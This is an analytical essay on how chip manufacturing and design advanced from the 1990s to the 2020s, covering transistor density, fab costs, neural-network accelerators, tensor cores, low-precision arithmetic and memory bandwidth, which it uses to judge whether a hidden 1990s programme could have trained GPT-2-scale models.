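At a fixed voltage, two generations of shrinking transistors quadruple the heat from each square millimetre. Manufacturers avoided this mainly by no longer raising clock speeds. Intel's first microprocessor ran at up to 740 kilohertz in 1971, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, about 5,000 times faster. The fastest desktop processors of the mid-2020s reach about 6 gigahertz. Danowitz and colleagues date the stagnation in clock speeds from 2000, although the fastest chips, such as the Pentium 4, kept getting faster until about 2004.

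Later transistors therefore increased a chip's capacity mostly by working in parallel. Horowitz and colleagues explain that if work can be divided, two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less power, because slower circuits need less voltage. The multiplications in a large matrix product are very easy to divide, but most programs of the time were not, so the end of Dennard scaling limited ordinary software more than it later limited neural networks.

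A programme with no concern for cost could have eased the limit by cooling its chips, since leakage falls steeply at low temperatures. A few supercomputers of the late 1980s ran in liquid nitrogen, which roughly doubled their speed. But cooling does not put more transistors on a chip, and leakage did not yet limit chips in the 1980s and 1990s.

### New materials and new shapes

Transistor density kept rising after the mid-2000s because engineers replaced one part of the chip after another. Several of these replacements kept small transistors and thin wires fast enough to be worth making, rather than making anything smaller.

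Manufacturers changed the wires first, beginning to replace aluminium with copper in the late 1990s. Thinner wires have more resistance, and the IBM group had calculated in 1974 that shrinking a chip would speed up its transistors but not the signals in its wires. Copper has roughly 40 per cent less resistance than aluminium, but it is hard to etch, so manufacturers cut trenches in the insulation, filled them with copper and polished away the excess. They also had to line each trench, because stray copper atoms ruin transistors.

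Strained silicon followed in 2003, in Intel's 90 nm process. Stretching or squeezing the crystal slightly lets charge move through it more easily. Intel squeezed some channels by growing a silicon-germanium alloy at both ends, where its atoms sit further apart than those in pure silicon. The transistor could then carry more current at the same size and voltage.

The insulator under the gate was a harder problem. By the mid-2000s it was about 1.2 nanometres thick, only a few atoms, and electrons passed through it. The solution was a material with a higher dielectric constant, or "high-k" (a different k from the shrinking factor), which could be thicker and still have the same effect on the channel. Intel introduced one based on hafnium in 2007, together with metal gates, because the older silicon gates worked poorly with it. A year earlier, Dennard and colleagues had written that the insulator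 could not be thinned further unless a high-k material succeeded. A LessWrong comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, likewise argues that throughout the period engineers knew of the limits long before they became critical, but were much less sure whether anyone would find a way round them.

The next change was to the transistor's shape. In a flat transistor, the gate controls the channel only from above, and when the channel is very short, current leaks along its underside. To reduce this leakage, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, demonstrated a transistor in the late 1990s whose channel stands up as a thin fin, with the gate covering three of its sides. Intel sold the first processors with fins in 2012. In the latest design, the gate completely surrounds the channel, which consists of several stacked thin sheets. TechSpot's *TSMC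 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* reports that TSMC began making these gate-all-around transistors in quantity in the last quarter of 2025. Samsung had started in 2022 with its 3 nm process.

The most recent change moves the power supply to the back of the wafer. Previously, power came from the front through the same stack of wiring as the signals, which in a 3 nm chip has more than 15 layers of metal. SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* explains that the wide power rails also take up room in every standard cell, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip. Removing the rails can make a cell about a sixth shorter. Intel already uses back-side power in its 18A process. TSMC aims to have its version ready for production in 2026, with 15 to 20 per cent less power use and up to 10 per cent more density than its improved 2 nm process. The density gain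 is less certain than the power saving. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites sources who partly attribute 18A's comparatively low density to back-side power.

The V100, on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, has copper wires and transistors with strained channels, high-k insulators and fins. A hidden programme building such a chip in the 1990s would have needed all of these as well as the lithography, and high-k insulators and fins were still research projects then.

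### From 350 nm to 2 nm

The table gives the density of seven chips. For the first six, density is the total number of transistors divided by the chip's area.

| Node | Year of chip | Million transistors per mm² | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1995 | 0.028 | Intel Pentium Pro |
| 180 nm | 2000 | 0.19 | Intel Pentium 4 |
| 90 nm | 2006 | 1.4 | Nvidia GeForce 8800 GTX |
| 40 nm | 2010 | 5.8 | Nvidia GeForce GTX 580 |
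| 12 nm | 2017 | 26 | Nvidia V100 |
| 4 nm | 2022 | 98 | Nvidia H100 |
| 2 nm | 2026 | 236–313 (densest logic only) | Apple A20 Pro |

From the Pentium Pro to the H100, density rose about 3,500-fold in 27 years, doubling every 2.3 years. The last row is not comparable with the others because it covers only the most tightly packed logic cells, and a whole chip, which includes memory and external connections, has a lower average density. Estimates differ even for these cells. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* gives 313 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's process, citing TechInsights, while TrendForce reports 236 million. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* warns that such figures depend strongly on the assumed mix of cells. A widely quoted figure of 171 million for TSMC's 5 nm process was wrong. It came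 from multiplying the previous process's density by a ratio from the company's publicity, according to Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*.

Node names do not help settle such questions. In the mid-1990s, "350 nm" was close to both the gate length and the half-pitch of the finest wires. Doubling the density means multiplying every length by about 0.7, so the names ran 350, 250, 180, 130, 90. Gate lengths then fell faster than the names, because shorter gates are faster, and were only 50 to 70 nm at the 90 nm node. After that, leakage made it difficult to shorten them further. Manufacturers used fins and more compact cells to increase density instead, but kept multiplying the name by 0.7 with each generation. By TrendForce's figures, neighbouring gates in a 2 nm process are about 45 nm apart. Density has risen at most about 11,000-fold since 350 nm, compared with the roughly 30,000-fold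 increase that the names imply.

### What a fab costs, and who paid

A leading fab cost one to two billion dollars in the mid-1990s, while a large one for 2 nm chips costs well over twenty billion. Most of the increase comes from dozens of extra process steps and much more expensive machines.

Most chipmakers could not keep up. Around 2001 some two dozen firms made chips at the 130 nm node or planned to. At 2 nm there are three (TSMC, Samsung and Intel), and the Japanese newcomer Rapidus is trying to join them. The clearest example is IBM, which had the research staff who worked out Dennard scaling and a long record of building chips for its own large computers, but sold too few chips to fill a modern fab. In 2014 it agreed to pay GlobalFoundries, another manufacturer, $1.5 billion to take its chip factories. Four years later GlobalFoundries gave up developing a 7 nm process.

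Governments were the main customers at first. Intel's *Moore's Law graph* says that the first integrated circuits, around 1960, mainly interested the military, and Moore wrote in 1965 that they were almost mandatory for new military systems. A secret lead in chips is easiest to imagine in those years, but a chip then held only about 50 components. By the 1990s the money came from people buying personal computers, games consoles and graphics cards, and later phones. These customers wanted hundreds of millions of nearly identical chips and replaced them every few years.

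Phones are the clearest example of consumers paying to develop manufacturing processes that AI later used. Apple put 7 nm chips in its phones in 2018 and 5 nm chips in 2020, each two years before Nvidia used the same generation of process for the A100 and H100 respectively. Small chips can use a new process earlier because defects fall more or less at random, so a large chip is more likely to contain one. If a new process leaves an average of one fatal defect in every five square centimetres, about 85 per cent of phone chips of 83 square millimetres will work, but only 19 per cent of chips as big as the A100. Designers of large chips partly offset this by including spare circuits. Phone makers can thus use a process early, and their orders pay for the wafers on which the manufacturer learns to reduce defects.

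The pattern has largely held at 2 nm. TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* notes that the first products are not AI chips for data centres, and TechNode's *Apple secures over half of TSMC's 2nm 2026 capacity* (2025) describes orders for phones, laptops and headsets. But AI now pays for a growing share. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2025 that both smartphones and AI would speed up 2 nm production in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*).

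### The price of a private fab

Suppose a secret programme in 1995 had built its own fab to make chips like the Pentium Pro. The fab costs $1 billion and lasts five years, which is $200 million a year. Staff, upkeep and engineering cost another $200 million a year, however little the fab produces. At full capacity it processes 20,000 wafers a month. A 200-millimetre wafer holds about 128 chips of this size, and if half of them work, the fab makes 15 million good chips a year at $26 each.

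Suppose the programme needs 10,000 chips a year. That is slightly more than the number of Pentium Pros in ASCI Red, the supercomputer installed in 1996–97 at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The fab can make them in less than six hours, but the annual bill is still about $400 million, so each chip costs $40,000, at a time when Intel was selling the fastest Pentium Pro for little more than $1,000. A smaller fab would cost less, but not in proportion, because even a minimal production line needs at least one of every kind of machine. The $40,000 also excludes the cost of developing the process.

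If the programme uses everything the fab can make, the cost per chip falls back to $26, but the programme is then no longer a small customer. That output, 15 million processors, would have been enough for about a quarter of the personal computers sold worldwide in 1995. At 35 watts each, the processors would draw more than 500 megawatts, before counting memory, networking or cooling. Their combined peak would be about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If one-third of that were usable, which is very optimistic for so many processors on 1990s networks, the machine would train GPT-2 in 12 days and GPT-3 in ten years.

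Having a commercial fab make a secret design among its ordinary orders would have been much cheaper. A few hundred wafers would hardly have stood out, but the programme would have received the same transistors as the fab's other customers.

### Laboratory transistors and factory transistors

The 1974 paper by Dennard and colleagues describes working transistors with channels as short as 0.5 micrometres. Processors did not reach the half-micrometre generation until the mid-1990s, so laboratory work on single transistors was about twenty years ahead of factory production. A believer in hidden technology could reasonably cite this gap, which comes from work that IBM published.

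IBM had made a test chip with transistors of various lengths for measurement. A laboratory can report its best device, but almost every transistor on a processor has to work, along with its wiring. The V100 has 21 billion transistors. At the Pentium Pro's density, they would cover three-quarters of a square metre, the area of about 3,800 Pentium Pros. That many Pentium Pros would draw about 130 kilowatts, compared with the V100's 300 watts, and run at roughly an eighth of its clock speed. A wealthy buyer in 1995 could have bought 3,800 Pentium Pros, or ten times as many, but could not have bought the V100's transistors at any price because no factory could make them.

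## The design record: from general processors to chips built for matrix arithmetic

The V100 has about as many transistors as 3,800 Pentium Pros. Those 3,800 processors have a combined peak of 7.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, while the V100 multiplies matrices of 16-bit numbers at a peak of about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly 160 times faster. Its higher clock speed accounts for a factor of nearly 8. The remaining factor of about 20 comes from design, meaning how the engineers arranged the transistors and how short they made the numbers.

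A secret lead is easier to imagine in chip design than in manufacturing, because a programme without its own fab could have designed a specialised chip and ordered it from someone else's fab.

### Where an ordinary processor's transistors go

To carry out an instruction, a processor reads it from memory, decodes it, fetches the numbers it refers to, does the operation and stores the result. Ordinary programs branch constantly and often need numbers that have not yet arrived from memory. To avoid waiting, the Pentium Pro predicted which way each branch would go, decoded instructions well ahead, carried out whichever ones were ready and then put the results back in order. It also kept copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories close to the arithmetic circuits. These features made unpredictable programs run faster, but they took up most of the chip. The floating-point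 circuits filled a small part of it and delivered at most one operation per clock tick.

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist, gives energy figures for a later processor of the same general kind, a phone chip from the early 2010s. One instruction takes about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), of which the circuit that adds two 16-bit integers uses 0.032, or about one part in 8,000. A floating-point multiplication takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as that addition, but more than 95 per cent of the instruction's energy still goes to operations other than the arithmetic.

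Matrix multiplication needs very little of this machinery. The order of the operations does not depend on the data, so the processor has nothing to guess. Each number is also used many times, because multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiply-adds but has only 2*n*² inputs. For 4 × 4 matrices, that is 64 multiply-adds on 32 numbers, whereas 64 separate instructions would fetch 128 numbers to multiply.

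By Dally's figures for a graphics chip, fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its inputs takes 30 picojoules, twenty times the 1.5 picojoules that a single 16-bit multiply-add uses. If one instruction starts a small matrix product instead, the arithmetic takes 110 picojoules, and the 30 picojoules of overhead are about a fifth of the total.

### The neural-network chips of around 1990

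As early as 1987, Mackie, Graf and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories argued in *Microelectronic Implementations of Connectionist Neural Networks* that useful neural networks would need special chips. Their designs spread the arithmetic circuits among the stored data so that less data had to move.

The best documented of the chips that followed is ANNA, also from Bell Labs. *An analog neural network processor with programmable topology* (Boser, Sackinger and colleagues, 1991) reports that it performed more than 2,000 multiplications and additions at once. It needed only 180,000 transistors because it did the arithmetic in analog circuits. A capacitor held each weight as an electric charge, a small circuit produced a current proportional to the weight times the input, and the currents from many such circuits added up on a shared wire. The analog design limited precision to 6 bits for the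 weights and 3 bits, or eight different values, for the inputs and outputs.

The ANNA chip's reduced precision was enough for reading handwritten digits. *Application of the ANNA neural network chip to high-speed character recognition* (Säckinger, Boser and colleagues, 1992) describes running a network with 136,000 connections on the chip at 1,000 characters a second. *A Neurocomputer Board Based on the ANNA Neural Network Chip* (Sackinger, Boser and Jackel) reports an error rate of 5.3 per cent on the chip and 4.9 per cent at full precision, a difference that retraining removed. But to get the errors down to 1 per cent, the retrained chip version had to reject 11.5 per cent of the digits as too doubtful, compared with 9.1 per cent for the full-precision network.

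Sackinger and colleagues mounted ANNA on a board that evaluated between 30 and 400 million connections a second, depending on the network. (One connection is one multiply-add, or two operations.) The signal processor next to it, a good general chip of the time, evaluated about 3 million on its own, so using ANNA was 10 to 100 times faster. The speedup was limited because the board could supply only about 5 megabytes of data a second. They estimated that a dedicated circuit for feeding the chip would make the board up to ten times faster.

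Intel's ETANN, announced in 1989, was a commercial product based on the same analog principle. WikiChip, an online reference on processors, lists it as having 64 artificial neurons, 10,240 weights and a speed of about 2 billion connections a second. CNAPS, from the Oregon company Adaptive Solutions, was digital. Its main chip had 64 simple processors that all executed the same instruction, each with its own small memory. Each processor did one multiply-add per clock cycle at 25 megahertz, so the chip could do 1.6 billion a second. CNAPS worked with 8- and 16-bit integers and was programmable, so unlike the analog chips it could also train a network at full speed.

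Training was the weak point of most of these designs. On the ANNA board, learning had to run on the slow signal processor. Alspector, Gupta and Allen's *Performance of a Stochastic Learning Microchip* describes a chip from the telephone research company Bellcore that learned by itself, but the task it learned in a few milliseconds was XOR, deciding whether two bits differ.

*Analog CMOS Neural Network with 32k Connections and a Programmable Architecture* (1990) reports over 100 billion connections a second from a Bell Labs chip that used less than a watt. These connections were binary, so each "multiplication" only compared two bits. Graf, Janow and colleagues, in *Reconfigurable Neural Net Chip with 32K Connections*, used the design to find edges and corners in images. It could not have made the small adjustments to weights that training requires. Someone looking for hidden AI in this period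 could calculate that 150 such chips would match the 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s needed to train GPT-2 in a year, but only by counting each binary connection as an ordinary multiplication and addition.

The CNAPS chip is a fairer comparison. It would take about 9,400 of them running at full speed to reach 3 × 10¹³ operations a second, and their combined memory would be too small even to hold GPT-2's weights.

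### How ordinary processors caught up

In the 1990s, a specialised chip's tenfold or even hundredfold speed lead over ordinary processors did not last. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that the performance of Intel's desktop processors grew fastest late in that decade, at slightly more than 69 per cent a year. At 70 per cent a year, ordinary processors close a tenfold gap in a little over four years and a hundredfold gap in less than nine. By 2000, Intel's Pentium III had a peak speed of about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, more than CNAPS reached with its short integers.

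The makers of special chips could have released new versions made on newer processes, but unlike Intel they had few customers to pay for them. The chips also sped up only part of the work. An ordinary processor still had to prepare images and process the results, and users had to learn unfamiliar software to get any benefit.

Once current leakage stopped the rise in clock speeds in the mid-2000s, a specialized chip could stay ahead of general processors for longer. Specialized chips still needed customers, and people who played computer games bought them.

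### Graphics chips

Drawing a three-dimensional scene means doing the same calculation for many points. The graphics chips of the 1990s did this with a fixed pipeline, a series of circuits that each did one job. Programmers could change the pipeline's settings but not the calculations it performed. Some circuits worked out which pixels a triangle covered, and others fetched the surface pattern or blended the colours. By the end of the decade, the pipeline also included the small matrix multiplications that place each corner of a triangle on the screen.

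From 2001, graphics chips let programmers write short programs, called shaders, to process the corners of triangles and the pixels inside them. Because a pixel's colour is a set of numbers, a few researchers were able to use shaders for other calculations by encoding their data as images. This was awkward, and half the chip could sit idle because corner shaders and pixel shaders ran on separate circuits.

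In 2006 Nvidia introduced a design called Tesla, which replaced the separate units with groups of identical cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues begin their history with Tesla because it was the first design to go into chips for data centres. The cores in a group carry out the same instruction on many pieces of data at once, so they share a single set of control circuits. Nvidia also introduced CUDA, software that let people program the cores in a version of C without having to express their work as graphics.

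The early advantage of graphics cards was modest. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's GTX 280 of 2008 at 6.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, about six times the peak of the best desktop processor of that year. The GTX 580 of 2010, which researchers later used to train the image network AlexNet, reached 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Neither card was designed for neural networks, but anyone could buy such cards in a shop and, from 2007, use them for matrix arithmetic.

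### Tensor cores and the TPU

Nvidia began adapting its data-centre chips to neural networks in 2016 with the P100, which had circuits that did 16-bit floating-point arithmetic twice as fast as 32-bit. It made the larger change a year later by adding tensor cores to the V100. Each tensor core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds a third in one clock tick, which amounts to 64 multiply-adds. The chip has 640 tensor cores and runs at 1.53 gigahertz, so, counting each multiply-add as two operations, it performs 640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 × 10⁹, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, operations a second.

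That is six times the P100's speed, with only 38 per cent more transistors and a slightly improved version of the same manufacturing process. Most of the speedup must therefore come from design, which makes this pair of chips unusually clear evidence of design's effect.

Google had already built a more specialised chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU. *The accelerator wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) reports that Google's engineers wanted to avoid doubling the company's data centres just to handle speech recognition, and that the TPU was 80 times more energy-efficient than ordinary processors on neural networks. The first version, in use from 2015, was a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers for 8-bit integers. Weights stay in place in the grid while inputs and partial sums pass from each multiplier to its neighbour every clock cycle, so each number that enters is used up to 256 times before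 it leaves. Computer scientists had described this arrangement, called a systolic array, in the late 1970s. At 700 megahertz the grid performs 9.2 × 10¹³ operations a second. The first version could only run trained networks, but the second, in 2017, could also train them.

The table shows Nvidia's chips across these changes, using figures from Epoch AI. The last column gives each chip's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or in 32-bit arithmetic if 16-bit was no faster.

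| Chip | Year | New in the design | Ordinary 32-bit FLOP/s | Fastest at 16 bits or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | | 3.9 × 10¹² | 3.9 × 10¹² |
| P100 | 2016 | 16-bit circuits | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹³ |
| V100 | 2017 | tensor cores | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| A100 | 2020 | larger tensor cores, skipping of zeros | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| H100 | 2022 | 8-bit floating point | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ |
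| B300 | 2025 | improved 4-bit arithmetic, two chips joined | 8 × 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |

Over thirteen years, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic became about 20 times faster and matrix arithmetic about 640 times faster. Designers also took transistors from other uses. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300 has very few circuits for 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need, and that 64-bit speed in Nvidia's best chips has fallen since the H100. The A100 could already multiply four-bit integers, and the B300's predecessor, the B200, added support for four-bit floating-point numbers in 2024. Nvidia has announced the next generation, Rubin, for the second half of 2026, and again advertises mainly its four-bit speed.

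Competitors copied the matrix unit fairly quickly. AMD added one in 2020 and Intel in 2022, and in 2025 AMD's best chip was slightly faster than Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic. A design lead that outsiders can see therefore lasts a few years. A hidden lead could last longer, but its owner would have had to do without the outside programmers who made CUDA useful.

### What shorter numbers save

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that sets its precision. The 32-bit format, FP32, uses 8 bits for the exponent and 23 for the fraction, and FP16 uses 5 and 10. Both formats have a leading 1 that is always there and so isn't stored, which makes the working lengths of the fractions 24 and 11 bits. A multiplier circuit works much like long multiplication on paper, multiplying every bit of one fraction by every bit of the other, so its area grows roughly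 with the square of the working length. An FP32 multiplier therefore takes up roughly 24²/11², or 4.8, times the area of an FP16 multiplier.

Dally's figures for circuits on a 45 nm process come out almost exactly there, with a ratio of 4.7:

| Operation | Area (µm²) | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 7,700 | 3.7 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1,640 | 1.1 |
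| 8-bit integer multiplication | 282 | 0.2 |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 4,184 | 0.9 |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 1,360 | 0.4 |

Shorter numbers also reduce data traffic, but only in proportion to their length. GPT-2's parameters take up 6 gigabytes at 32 bits and 3 at 16, and the same wires can deliver twice as many 16-bit numbers per second. This is probably why halving the format usually makes chips twice as fast rather than four times as fast. Extra multipliers are useless if the wires cannot supply them with numbers, and the circuits that add up the products still work with longer numbers.

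Using shorter numbers did little to speed up arithmetic on older machines. A Pentium Pro's floating-point circuits took as long to process a short number as a long one, and Cray's supercomputers of the 1970s and 1980s were built around 64-bit numbers. Intel's MMX instructions of 1997 handled four 16-bit integers at a time, which could have made arithmetic a few times faster. But on the machines of 1990, today's low-precision methods would mainly have saved memory.

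### How coarse training can be

A trained network can run well on short numbers, as ANNA showed. Training needs more precision because it makes a huge number of tiny corrections to the weights. Near 1, neighbouring FP16 numbers are up to 0.001 apart. If a weight equals 1 and the correction is 0.0001, the sum rounds back to 1, so even a thousand such corrections in a row leave the weight unchanged.

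The usual remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in FP32 and apply the corrections there. The computer makes 16-bit copies for the matrix products, which are nearly all of the work, and adds up the results at 32 bits. Small corrections can still be lost, because FP16 rounds anything much below 6 × 10⁻⁸ to zero. To prevent this, developers multiply the error by a large constant before the backward pass and divide it out afterwards. BF16, which Google introduced for its TPUs, mostly avoids the problem by keeping FP32's 8 exponent bits and cutting the fraction to 7 bits. It has since become the standard choice for training, which suggests that networks need a wide range of sizes more than precise values.

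Eight bits also work, with care. The Chinese company DeepSeek did most of the matrix products for its V3 model of 2024 in FP8. At four bits a number can take only 15 values, from −6 to 6, so each group of 16 or 32 numbers shares a scale factor. ANNA used a simple form of this, with a 4-bit scale factor for each neuron. Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that a 12-billion-parameter model trained mostly in four bits performed almost as well as an 8-bit version. However, they kept some layers at higher precision, and Nvidia sells the four-bit hardware, so it is too early to call four bits sufficient for the largest models.

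There isn't much left to gain here. From four bits a designer can halve the length twice more and then has a single bit.

### Dividing the gain between design and manufacturing

Dally compares the K20X of 2012 with the H100 and finds a gain of about 1,000 in the speed of running a network on one chip, from 3.94 to 4,000 trillion operations a second. He divides it into four factors:

- **Number format**, from 32 bits to 8: about 16
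- **Complex instructions**, mainly tensor cores: about 12.5
- **Manufacturing**, from 28 nm to 5 nm: about 2.5
- **Sparsity**, which means skipping two numbers in every four if they are zero: about 2

The product of these factors is 1,000. Dally's account attributes nearly all of it to design, a finding that favors his employer, which designs chips but doesn't make them and where he is chief scientist. The arithmetic also obscures manufacturing's contribution. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and the K20X has 7.1 billion, an elevenfold increase that came mostly from better manufacturing and partly from a larger chip. The tensor cores needed some of those transistors, but Dally attributes their whole contribution to instructions.

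Google's first TPU makes it easier to separate design gains from manufacturing gains, because it was made on a 28 nm process, like the K20X. By Dally's measure it was about 23 times faster than the K20X, and none of that gain came from newer transistors. The H100 without sparsity is another 22 times faster than the TPU, through a mix of newer transistors, a bigger chip, much more power and further design work. The comparison is rough, since the TPU was far less versatile than either GPU and often had to wait for data. But it suggests that design and shorter number formats account for roughly half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and manufacturing and chip size for most of the rest.

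Fuchs and Wentzlaff used the datasheets of about 2,600 processors and graphics chips to build a model that predicts a chip's speed from its process, area, clock speed and power. They divided a chip's actual gain by the predicted gain to get its "chip specialisation return", the part due to better use of the same transistors. Between the 130 nm and 16 nm generations, the performance per unit area of chips made solely for mining Bitcoin improved 510-fold. Better transistors account for a factor of 307 and specialisation for a factor of 1.7. Graphics chips became 13 to 16 times faster at rendering games over several generations, with a specialisation return between 1.0 and 1.6.

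The large gains came from moving to a new kind of chip. The best Bitcoin chips beat an ordinary processor by a factor of about 600,000, and much of the gain from specialisation arrived with the first of them. Later progress tracked improvements in transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expect a limit, the "accelerator wall", because there are only so many ways to arrange one calculation on a chip. In their data, neural network hardware seemed to be at an earlier stage of development. The return from specialisation on reprogrammable chips rose up to sixfold in a few years, although the fastest designs owed more of their speed to using a larger share of the chip.

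Their graphics data ends in 2017 and measures performance in games, so it leaves out tensor cores. I read the later history as another one-off jump of the kind they describe, spread over several generations of chips as Nvidia enlarged the matrix units and used fewer bits for each number.

*Defying Moore*, an article that promotes a specialised design on the older 12 nm process, estimates how much speed newer manufacturing alone would add. Going from 12 nm to 3 nm would make pure arithmetic 14.5 times faster on a chip of the same size. For language models, the article assumes that about a quarter of the time goes on moving data to and from memory, which smaller transistors do not speed up. That alone limits the gain to less than four times, and the full model gives 2.9. Dally's estimate of 2.5 for manufacturing is for peak speed, which does not depend on memory, so the closeness of the two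 figures should not count as agreement.

### "Huang's law" and the objection to it

The thousandfold gain is called Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* credits the magazine IEEE Spectrum with coining the term and a *Wall Street Journal* column with spreading it. Huang presented a newer version in 2024, with a thousandfold gain in only eight years, from the P100 to the B200.

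Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the P100's figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200's is for 4-bit numbers with half of them skipped. At 16 bits with nothing skipped, the B200 is about 115 times as fast as the P100. Part of that gain comes from joining two chips in one package, which together draw more than three times the P100's power. The law implies growth of 138 per cent a year, but their analysis of 102 Nvidia chips at 16 bits found 62 per cent, or 73 per cent when skipped numbers are counted. They also doubt that the trend can continue, because number formats cannot keep shrinking.

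I think they are right about the forecast and about calling it progress in general computing. But for someone who only wants to run a trained network, a 4-bit operation that gives nearly the same answer is a real saving. Their own figure of 62 per cent also includes one halving of the format, because they use 32-bit speeds for the years before 2016, when there were no 16-bit circuits. Epoch AI, which separates ordinary from tensor arithmetic and includes other manufacturers, gets 36 per cent.

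Someone who assesses a claim of early AI by running Huang's law backwards from today will greatly overestimate how far the chips of 2000 fell short. It is safer to start from a real chip of the period.

### What a secret designer could have built in 1995

Suppose a programme in 1995 had known what designers know now and had ordered a matrix chip from a commercial fab. In Dally's 45 nm figures, a 16-bit multiplier with a 32-bit adder takes up about 5,800 square micrometres. At the Pentium Pro's density, it would take up roughly one square millimetre. If the chip were as large as a Pentium Pro and half its area were used for arithmetic, it would have room for about 100 of these units. At 100 megahertz, they would reach 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a hundred times the Pentium Pro's peak.

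This figure is generous. The processor in Sony's PlayStation 2, which went on sale in 2000 and was designed for this kind of arithmetic, reached about 6 × 10⁹ FLOP/s with smaller transistors, although it used 32-bit numbers. Even so, the figure is within the range of 10 to 100 that the Bell Labs group measured.

At one-third utilisation, training GPT-2 in a year would take about 4,500 of these chips, or some 70 wafers if half the chips work, which is a tiny order for a fab. GPT-3 would take 1.5 million chips, more than 150 times the number of processors in ASCI Red, and nobody in the 1990s got anywhere near that many to work as one machine.

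As far as arithmetic goes, I can't rule out a secret GPT-2 in the mid-1990s from the design record alone. But the programme would have had to choose 16-bit training long before anyone had shown that it works for a model of this size, and design the chip for a kind of network that nobody described in public until 2017. Bell Labs also had trouble keeping a single chip supplied with data, and the programme would have had to supply 4,500.

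## The design record: memory, packaging and optical links

The fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in training depends largely on how long it waits for data from memory and from other chips. Adding up the peak speeds of many old chips does not account for these delays.

### Operations per byte

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines arithmetic intensity as the number of FLOP a calculation performs for each byte it loads from memory. The matching ratio for a chip is its peak speed in FLOP per second divided by its memory bandwidth, the bytes per second that memory can deliver. If the calculation's intensity is below the chip's ratio, the chip spends part of its time waiting for data.

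Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) work this out for Nvidia's H100 in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. With 8-bit numbers, the chip can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but its memory delivers only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, so it must perform about 600 FLOP per byte to run at full speed. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes 2*n*³ FLOP and moves at least 3*n*² bytes (two matrices in, one out), an intensity of 2*n*/3 FLOP per byte. The matrices must therefore be about 900 numbers wide for the chip to reach full speed. If they are a quarter as wide, its speed falls by the same factor.

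When an H100 runs GPT-2 for a single user, it generates one token at a time and uses each of the 1.5 billion weights once per token. At 8 bits per weight, reading the weights takes 0.45 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.0015 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Training greatly reduces this idle time because the chip uses each weight for thousands of tokens after fetching it once.

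In 1995, processors were getting faster at a higher rate than memory, and the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee called the resulting problem the "memory wall". Fetching data from a separate memory chip also takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from the processor's own memory, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

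Training needs far more memory than running the finished model. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) count 16 bytes per parameter for 16-bit training with Adam, the most common optimiser (the method that turns measured errors into corrections). The weight and its gradient, which the backward pass produces, take two bytes each. A 32-bit master copy of the weight takes four. Adam also keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, which take four bytes each.

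GPT-2 therefore needs 24 gigabytes and GPT-3 about 2.8 terabytes, not counting intermediate results, which can take up even more memory. For GPT-2, Rajbhandari and colleagues put these results at about 60 gigabytes when the model processes 32 passages of 1,000 tokens at once. Discarding most of them and recalculating them later reduces this to 8 gigabytes but requires about a third more computation.

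The largest V100 had 32 gigabytes of memory, so GPT-3's parameters, gradients and averages alone would have filled 88 V100s. A good office PC of 1996 had perhaps 32 megabytes. Holding GPT-2 in training would have taken 750 such PCs, and holding GPT-3 would have taken about 87,000.

### Memory beside the processor

Memory bandwidth is the number of data wires times the speed of each. The Pentium Pro had 64 data wires to its memory, each carrying 66 million bits a second, for a total of about 530 megabytes a second. The GTX 580 graphics card of 2010 had 384 much faster wires. A circuit board has little room for more wires because they are wide and the contacts under a chip's package are far apart.

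High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses finer wiring to fit more connections between memory and processor. The manufacturer thins several memory chips, stacks them and connects them through tiny metal-filled holes in the silicon. The stack sits next to the processor on an interposer, a slice of silicon with wires much finer than a circuit board's. Each stack can have 1,024 data wires. The H100 has five stacks, so it has 5,120 wires, each carrying about 5.2 billion bits a second, for a total of 3.35 terabytes a second. The wires are only millimetres long, which saves energy. The newest generation, HBM4, doubles the number of data wires to 2,048 per stack.

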